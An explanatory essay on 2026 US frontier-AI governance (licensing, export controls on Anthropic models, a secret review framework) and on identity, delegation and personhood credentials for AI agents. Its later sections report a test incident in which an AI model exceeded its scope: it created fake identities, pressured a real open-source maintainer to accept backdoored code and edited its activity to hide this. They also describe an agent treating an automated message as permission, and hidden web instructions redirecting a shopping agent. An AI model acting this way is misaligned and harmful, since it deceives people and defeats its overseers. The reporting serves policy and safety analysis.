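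Tests of ability are also getting harder to design. In June, METR tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that plans to verify developers' safety claims are advancing faster than the science. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to disprove.

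Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. A licensing law could create authority that the company could not revoke and set rules on conflicts of interest. It would not supply better tests, and the regulator would probably have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

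### The case for approval, and its costs

The main reason to require approval is that some harm is irreversible. Paying damages can't revive the victims of an engineered virus. For harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, opponents can reasonably argue that officials could wait for the first signs of trouble, because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. Waiting fails if the first sign is the disaster itself, or if thieves steal the model before release.

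Requiring approval could also control a developer that could not pay for all the harm it might cause. In the earlier example of the $1 trillion accident, an authority could make the $1 billion precaution a condition of the licence. An official who approves a dangerous model doesn't pay for the mistake either, but doesn't profit from the launch. Officials may be more tempted to refuse too often than to approve too often, because the public would blame them for a disaster but might never hear about a medicine that a blocked model would have discovered.

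Delay is the most predictable drawback. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, points out that developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. If Larch's model would be the best on the market for six months, a two-month review would use up a third of that time. Testing during training would reduce the delay, and the law could set a deadline for the review. But Congress would then have to decide what happens when officials miss it. The deadline would achieve little if the model stayed blocked, but if the model went on sale automatically, an overworked authority would end up approving models it had not tested.

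A licence could also protect the companies that already dominate the industry, as Smith warns. An application that costs $20 million would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project, but 40 per cent to the cost of a $50 million one. Exempting small developers would solve most of this problem, but large ones would still be well placed to influence the tests because they employ so many of the people who understand the models. Rivals and the public could spot favouritism more easily if the authority published its criteria and explained each decision.

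Expertise is also in short supply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models that developers submit voluntarily, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so that would come to $10 million to $20 million for each. This should pay for serious inspections of security and monitoring, where experts already know what to look for. A good test for misalignment would take longer, since researchers still have to invent one.

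Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are particularly hard to license. If Larch publishes an approved model and a student retrains it to ignore its safeguards, officials can't realistically make every such student apply for a licence. Holding Larch responsible for everything strangers do to its model might end open publication, which many researchers and small companies depend on. Before approving a release, the authority could instead measure how easily someone can remove the safeguards. Approval matters more for these models than for others because nobody can recall them once they are released.

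A foreign developer might not apply for a licence. The authority could bar it from selling to American customers or renting American data centres, but a criminal could still download a model published abroad. While American companies build the most capable models, the licence would cover the systems that could do the most harm, so critics go too far when they conclude that it would handicap those companies without making anyone safer. If foreign developers caught up, an American licence would offer much less protection without agreements between governments.

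### Legal challenges in the United States

An American developer could also challenge the licence in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Judges have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. Two courts sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but the appeals court later withdrew its opinion. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which only a computer can interpret. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. Even so, they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI strong protection.

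If the First Amendment applies, a licence is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts allow some of these, such as permits for marches. Mark and Scher explain that the law may need to set clear standards, require a prompt decision, let the applicant go to court and make the government justify a refusal. The last requirement could transform the scheme, because a safety case makes Larch prove that its model is safe, while a court might make the government prove that it is not. With evidence as uncertain as METR's, whichever side has to prove its case could lose. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has a similar worry about a draft federal bill by Anthropic, which seems to him to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model.

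A court would be more lenient towards rules that don't concern what a model can say. The government would only have to show that a requirement to keep weights secure was substantially related to an important public interest. A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon is about content, so the government would probably have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass. But in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control of AI.

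Once Larch had a licence, the government would normally have to give it notice and a chance to respond before taking the licence away, though it could act first in an emergency. Mark and Scher think due process claims pose little threat to a licensing scheme, as long as the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

The authority might struggle to keep its rules up to date. Before it changed its testing standards, it would usually have to send a draft to the White House for up to 90 days of review, take public comments for another 30 to 60, and send the final version back for up to 90 more. These steps can take eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would quadruple in that time. Congress could exempt the authority from some of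 these steps, but it would still have to explain its choices carefully, because courts strike down rules they find arbitrary.

Licensing would require a new law. In 2022 the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models. They also doubt that the president could create a scheme under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law mainly about securing supplies for national defence. Without a licensing law, the executive branch relied on executive orders and export controls when it intervened in model releases in 2026.

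## Government control of model releases in the United States in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company gave access only to 50 organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. No licensing law required Anthropic to comply, but within two months the government had found other ways to control who could use a model.

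### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

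The order places the 30 days before a model's release to other trusted partners, although people often describe them as a review before public release. Suppose Larch, the developer that needed a licence in the earlier example, plans to give a covered model to power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

Section 3 of the order, which establishes these arrangements, ends by saying that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce that limit.

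The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. The classified test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking might not be covered. The scheme would also have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

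Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains why most developers would probably join. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer can find out only by approaching the government. Taking part may also give a developer an advantage over competitors, since it helps decide who gets early access. Reddy also considers that a developer could stay away and bet that the government would do nothing. This bet began to look much riskier ten days after the order.

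### How a letter became a licence requirement

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way round some of Fable's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

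American exporters can normally check published rules to see whether a product needs a licence for a particular country. What lawyers call an "is-informed" letter lets the Commerce Department privately impose a licence requirement on one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter does not formally forbid a sale, but the company breaks the law if it sells before receiving a licence, so the letter is in effect a ban if the department never grants one.

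The department can also impose the licence requirement more easily than it can grant a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that no such review took place before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

The requirement reached people inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. Under the department's theory, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian engineer working in Chicago on a visa, just as it did to serve someone in Toronto. It also needed one to let its own foreign staff use the models.

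Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A billing address may show where a customer lives, but not her citizenship. If 100 million of its users were foreign, even a check that wrongly cleared only 1 per cent of them would have led to a million unlicensed exports. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter still allowed it to serve.

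The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can use that data to separate its customers by nationality, another letter might not force it to withdraw a model worldwide.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a separate regulation, lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some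 basis for concern about this risk, but finds no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreigner in every country.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's customers received anything the law controls. A user in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

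Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, since a competitor can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. The government's theory is more convincing for foreign staff who can access the weights directly.

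Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter, while Anthropic chose to negotiate. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended most of what Legion wanted a court to stop.

### The return of Fable and the staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations on a list attached to a new letter, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could name every organisation that would use it.

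Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. A licensing authority might well have attached similar conditions. Anthropic also promised to give officials more early access to powerful models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

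Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, about 20 companies got a preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

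OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wide release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It is unclear how free the company was to refuse. The government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market, but OpenAI might have accepted a 12-day delay anyway to stay on good terms with officials.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

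On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete. The next day officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

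The executive order requires only the cyber test to be classified. Keeping the test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. There is much less reason to hide the procedure. Larch would want to know who makes the decision, how long they can take and what it can do if it disagrees, and publishing that information would not help a hacker.

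Secrecy also favours the companies that were invited. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Officials told the companies at the August meeting that they would not test open-weight models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This decision spares smaller developers some work, but it leaves untested the models that nobody can recall after release.

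### The dispute over approval without a statute

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together created a licence, though no single step did. The president's officials now influence what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, fears that a president could abuse this power. In its hypothetical example, the government secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic one. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

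Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, comes to a similar conclusion for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He opposes formal approval like that which the Food and Drug Administration gives medicines, but he thinks the White House's informal process may be worse. A regulator set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons, tie its decisions to specific risks and let companies appeal, while the informal process requires none of this.

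The two think tanks propose different replacements for it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and even that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The center wants a law that requires disclosure, gives companies access to the courts, and perhaps lets Congress override a restriction. Londoño wants a law that applies only to significant risks and leaves industry to lead development.

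Officials say the June letter responded to a real danger. Kessler told the House committee that the government had acted on its own assessment of the danger of the model spreading, not because of a phone call. When a congresswoman asked who had done the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. Anthropic says researchers there later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, in the company's summary, considered both extraordinarily strong. Kessler also said he did not believe that more regulation "equates to more national security".

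Other officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. One said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken their concerns seriously, even though it knew Fable would be the first test case for the executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw the model within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sources were anonymous and had an interest in defending their own side. A published record of the exchange would have settled much of the disagreement.

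Suspicion of the government's motives also comes from a court fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic. They have been fighting since February over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about military uses of the company's models. This does not prove that the export controls were a punishment, and the government also restricted OpenAI within two weeks. However, the government sent OpenAI a request before its model launched, rather than an order three days after launch, as it did with Anthropic.

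The best argument for what the government did is the need for speed. If a model could help a foreign intelligence service break into power stations, it would be foolish to wait eight months for a new regulation. But Congress could let officials block a model the same day and require them to publish their reasons within, say, two weeks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe models, through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

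The claim that developers cooperate voluntarily is harder to defend. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer that cooperates because of this threat is much like an applicant for a licence, but has no published test to pass.

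Mark and Scher's conditions for a licence that might survive a First Amendment challenge include clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and neither episode met these conditions.

| | Licence under a statute | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | A law that clearly grants it | Export-control law, used in a new way | A request |
| Who must comply | Every developer the law covers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
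| Standard | Published in advance | None published | None published |
| Reasons | Given in writing | No specific reason in the letter | General security concerns |
| Time limit | A deadline for the decision | None, but officials lifted the controls after 18 days | None, but officials cleared the launch after 12 days |
| Way to object | A court, where officials may have to justify a refusal | Negotiation, or a lawsuit on uncertain ground | No formal decision to challenge |

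The missing standard is probably the most serious gap. Anthropic worked with government testers in the weeks before it launched Fable, and still had to withdraw the model three days after launch. Another developer could not have learned from this how to avoid a similar withdrawal. Suing would also have been difficult, because the export-control statute exempts the department from most of the usual rules for challenging agency decisions.

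However, both interruptions were shorter than the two-month review that would have used up a third of Larch's lead. An informal process can be quick when officials want an agreement, but developers have little protection if officials do not want one.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluations and an independent board committee to review reports on how well the controls were working.

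The executive order mostly deals with who gets a model with strong hacking skills, whereas the accord also covers whether a developer can control its own models before anybody buys them. The committee might be useful if it hears concerns that managers would rather ignore. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and that these went unheeded.

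No one announced a way to enforce the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sometimes act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step but said it left other questions unanswered. His July criticism of secret standards does not apply to the accord in the same way, because the White House released the text. But the accord did not replace the unpublished framework or end the government's power to send another letter.

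### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force.

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, which the Yicai article describes as a bipartisan House bill, are pending. The Center for American Progress sees them as early attempts to address problems that the June controls exposed, including when the government may restrict a model and who can review that decision. Senators have also drafted a bill based on a duty of care. Such a duty usually works like negligence law, so it would not by itself require permission to release a model. Opponents have blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board.

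The Congressional Research Service mentions two further proposals. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. The Remote Access Security Act is narrower than either, but it could matter most directly if the events of June were repeated, because it would fix the weakest part of the government's legal case.

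Members of both parties have complained about the government's methods. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it was using. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

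According to the Yicai article, OpenAI favours a single national standard that would replace state laws. Anthropic wants compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models, and would keep the state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong. Google proposes a federally supervised, industry-backed body to check voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open-weight models, saying that these models increase competition and help people defend their computers.

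Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if the next Congress passed one, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house.

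## Proving who is acting: people, AI agents and content

Anthropic switched off Fable for everyone in June 2026 because it could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company may want to know other things besides nationality about whoever is using its service, and proving one of them often doesn't prove the others.

Suppose a shop gets a message ordering a €350 mixer for Ana. The shop may want to know whether a real person is behind the order or someone has invented a thousand customers to use up its discount codes. It may also want to know whether that person is Ana and, if an AI agent sent the message, whether Ana allowed it to spend that much. If the message includes a bank receipt, the shop needs to know that it came from the bank. These checks are separate because a real person could be a thief using Ana's name, and Ana's own agent could buy something she never asked for. DiResta's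 *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* makes a similar distinction between personhood, identity and delegation. It adds that labels on AI-generated content authenticate the content and not whoever posted it.

Digital signatures can help with all four claims. Ana's phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key that anyone may see. In a toy version, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign the message "5", the phone raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 14. The shop raises 14 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to "6", the check would have failed. An attacker could work out the private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way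 to split those.

The signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true or that the key belongs to Ana. To prove the key is hers, somebody the shop trusts, such as her bank, has to sign a statement linking the public key to her name.

### One purchase by an agent

Ana wants an agent to find the mixer and buy it. She proves her identity to her bank with a passport when she opens the account, and with a fingerprint on her phone after that. The bank signs the statement about her key.

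She then signs a delegation that names the agent's public key and lets the agent buy one mixer for no more than €400 before Friday, for delivery to her home. When the agent finds one for €350, it signs the order with its own key and sends it to the shop with the delegation and the bank's statement.

The shop has to authenticate both the agent and Ana's decision to delegate, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The shop checks the agent's signature against the key in the delegation, and Ana's signature against the key in the bank's statement. It also checks that the order is within her limits and that she has not cancelled the delegation. Then it records everything in a log and sends the bank a copy, so that neither can later change the record unnoticed.

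If two mixers arrive, the log should show who is at fault. The delegation allowed one, so the shop should have refused the second order. Ana's complaint would be much weaker if she had told the agent to buy "whatever the kitchen needs".

Many agents do not work like this yet. South finds that they often act indistinguishably from their users, so nobody could tell from the shop's records whether Ana or her agent had placed the order. Agents that click through websites like a person also bypass controls that companies built for connections between programs. In September 2025 Google published a payments protocol based on signed mandates similar to Ana's, but it protects her only if her agent, her bank and the shop all use it.

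### When every signature is valid

A thief who gets control of Ana's phone can produce valid signatures. Requiring a fingerprint for each purchase would help, and *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that a company called Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. But thieves can also attack account recovery. DiResta describes scammers who took over other people's accounts without breaking any cryptography. They asked Meta's AI chatbot to add email addresses to the accounts, then used those addresses to reset the passwords.

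Once Ana notices the theft, she can cancel her credential, but only shops that check for cancellations will refuse it. If a shop contacts the issuer at every sale, the issuer can learn where Ana shops. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Nearly 100 Experts Are Saying "No Phone Home"* describes how companies could combine such records to track people. The shop could instead download a list of cancelled credentials every hour, which reveals less about Ana but gives the thief up to an hour to spend her money.

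Delegating too broadly can do as much damage as a theft. If Ana lets her agent buy "anything useful" for up to €400, and a web page contains hidden instructions to buy gift cards, the agent may obey them, and every signature will be valid. *What proof of human presence must mean* (Gervais, 2026) calls for a person's approval to be deliberate and tied to a specific action, which would give Ana a chance to notice the gift cards. But South expects people to face thousands of requests and to start approving them by reflex. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, reading them will take Ana 33 minutes. A reasonable compromise would let the agent make small, familiar purchases alone and ask about the rest.

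The check also has to be outside the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) found that an OpenAI model in simulated hacking exercises often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as authorisation. A shop or bank that required Ana's signature would not accept an automated reply as her consent, even if the agent did.

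Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose Ana's agent asks five sub-agents to search different shops and gives each a copy of her delegation. Each can then show a shop valid permission to spend €400 on a mixer, so together they can spend €2,000. To prevent this, Ana's agent would have to sign a narrower delegation for each sub-agent, and the bank would have to count all their spending against one limit. South finds that the industry lacks clear ways to narrow permissions as they pass down a chain.

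### Proving personhood without a name

A forum can stop one person from posing as hundreds without knowing anyone's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. The issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company, checks that an applicant, Ana, exists and that it has not given her a credential before, perhaps by looking at her passport or scanning her iris. It then adds one public key for her to a list of valid keys, and she keeps the private key.

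When Ana joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a private key matching some key on the list without revealing which one. The phone also computes a code from her credential and the forum's name, say 7F3. She would get 7F3 every time she tried to join, so she cannot use the credential to open a second account or to come back if the forum bans her. A dating site would get a different code, say K92, and the two companies could not match the codes even if they pooled their records with the issuer.

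Each issuer gives Ana only one credential, but if ten issuers each give her one and the forum accepts them all, she can open ten accounts. If 50 of the 1,000 people voting in an online consultation use ten credentials each and the rest use one, those 50 cast 500 of the 1,450 votes, or 34 per cent instead of 5.

Adler and colleagues accept some duplication because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part, and because ten accounts do far less damage than ten thousand. The forum could reduce duplication by accepting fewer issuers. Issuers that rely on the same passport could also find a way to check privately whether somebody has already used it with another issuer.

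People may also rent out their credentials. If each one rented for €5, a political campaign could get 1,000 accounts for €5,000. Short expiry dates would make the campaign pay again, but honest users would also have to renew more often. Issuers may also be careless. DiResta reports that in leaked audio from 2025, the founder of Humanity Protocol admitted that the network had verified only about 1 million of its roughly 9 million "Human IDs" as human.

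Limiting the number of agents is harder, because they have no irises to scan and can be copied for almost no money. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests that a statement from the operator or a deposit might establish an agent's uniqueness. If each agent needed a €100 deposit, someone running 10,000 fake customers would have to tie up €1 million, while an honest firm with 50 agents would need €5,000. Adler and colleagues propose letting people link agents to their credentials, so that a site could see that 50 bidders in an auction belonged to one person without learning who that person was.

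### The fake accounts of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI model invented people without being asked to, during an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

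In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the model kept this up for 34 hours and vouched for itself through a fake account. After someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

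In some runs, faulty instructions had led the model to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is also unsure how far the model understood that its targets were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as going beyond the intended scope, though all nine took place under the same unusual conditions.

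Ordinary sign-up checks failed to stop AI models from opening accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model got past GitHub's checks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six other internet companies and solved four CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep software out. A personhood credential would have been a much bigger obstacle, because Mythos 5 would have needed one from a real person to open a second account and praise its own code, and it could not get one by solving a puzzle.

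It might still have submitted the code from a single account, and someone would still have had to read it. Credentials would also have helped little once an account existed. AISI found that one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents discovered and used them.

The maintainer could have learned from a signed delegation that the contributor was an agent in an AISI test with permission to attack only a simulated network. But an agent that is trying to deceive people will not present one, so GitHub would have to reject any software without a delegation and find some way to recognise software posing as a person. AISI was better placed to enforce the limit by blocking connections to everything the agents did not need, which it now plans to do. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure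 in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. He is probably right about AISI, whose security team noticed the activity only after it had gone on for days. The maintainer, however, could not monitor AISI's computers and had only the accounts as evidence.

Credentials are more useful when nobody admits to running the agent. DiResta describes an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator was difficult to identify. If the site had required agents to link to a personhood credential, it could have suspended the operator without knowing his name. The credential alone would not have allowed Shambaugh to sue the operator or an insurer to recover a loss from him, because both would need a named defendant.

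### Identity checks on customers

Checking customers' identities would not have prevented the July incident, because Anthropic already knew who AISI was. Such checks are meant for customers who want to hide their identities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on them. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for ordinary use. If each account had required a different verified person or business, the companies would have had to find about 24,000 of them.

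Since 2025, OpenAI has required some business customers to show a government identity document before using certain models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, but a determined company could pay people to lend theirs. AI tools can also fake a selfie of somebody holding a driving licence, according to Adler and colleagues.

Checks are easier to justify for companies that rent out computing power. Few customers want 50,000 chips for 100 days, as Larch did, so a cloud company could spend weeks investigating each one for little money compared with the bill. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model. It had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it. Even with such a rule, a customer could rent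 5,000 chips from each of ten companies, and no company would see the whole project unless the companies shared information.

Banks have the longest experience with these checks. Coin Center's *Tear Down this Walled Garden* (2025) cites estimates that authorities intercept much less than 1 per cent of illicit money, despite the cost of the checks and the personal data that banks collect. They leave out criminals who never managed to open an account, and Coin Center campaigns for cryptocurrency users, many of whom want fewer checks. Still, the estimates are a good reason not to expect too much from checking names, particularly as nobody can tell from a name what a customer will do with a model. People can also download open-weight models without becoming customers.

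### Signed records and watermarks

Readers may know who posted a picture without knowing where it came from. A camera can sign each photograph as it takes it, and editing software can add signed entries about later changes. Adobe, Microsoft, Google and several camera makers support C2PA, the main standard for such records. If Ana's newspaper publishes a signed photo of a flood, readers can check that the file came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered it since the last entry. They cannot be sure there was a flood, because someone could have photographed a screen. In 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign a picture from another camera.

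Signed records are also easy to lose. Screenshots don't include them, and many websites remove them from uploaded files. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only one told viewers that it was not real. A missing record is therefore almost useless for judging whether a picture is genuine.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot or copying and pasting. One common method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible words into two equal groups at each step, then makes the model favour one group. In a passage of 200 words, ordinary writing would use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of 140 is nearly six standard deviations above that average, and the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10 million.

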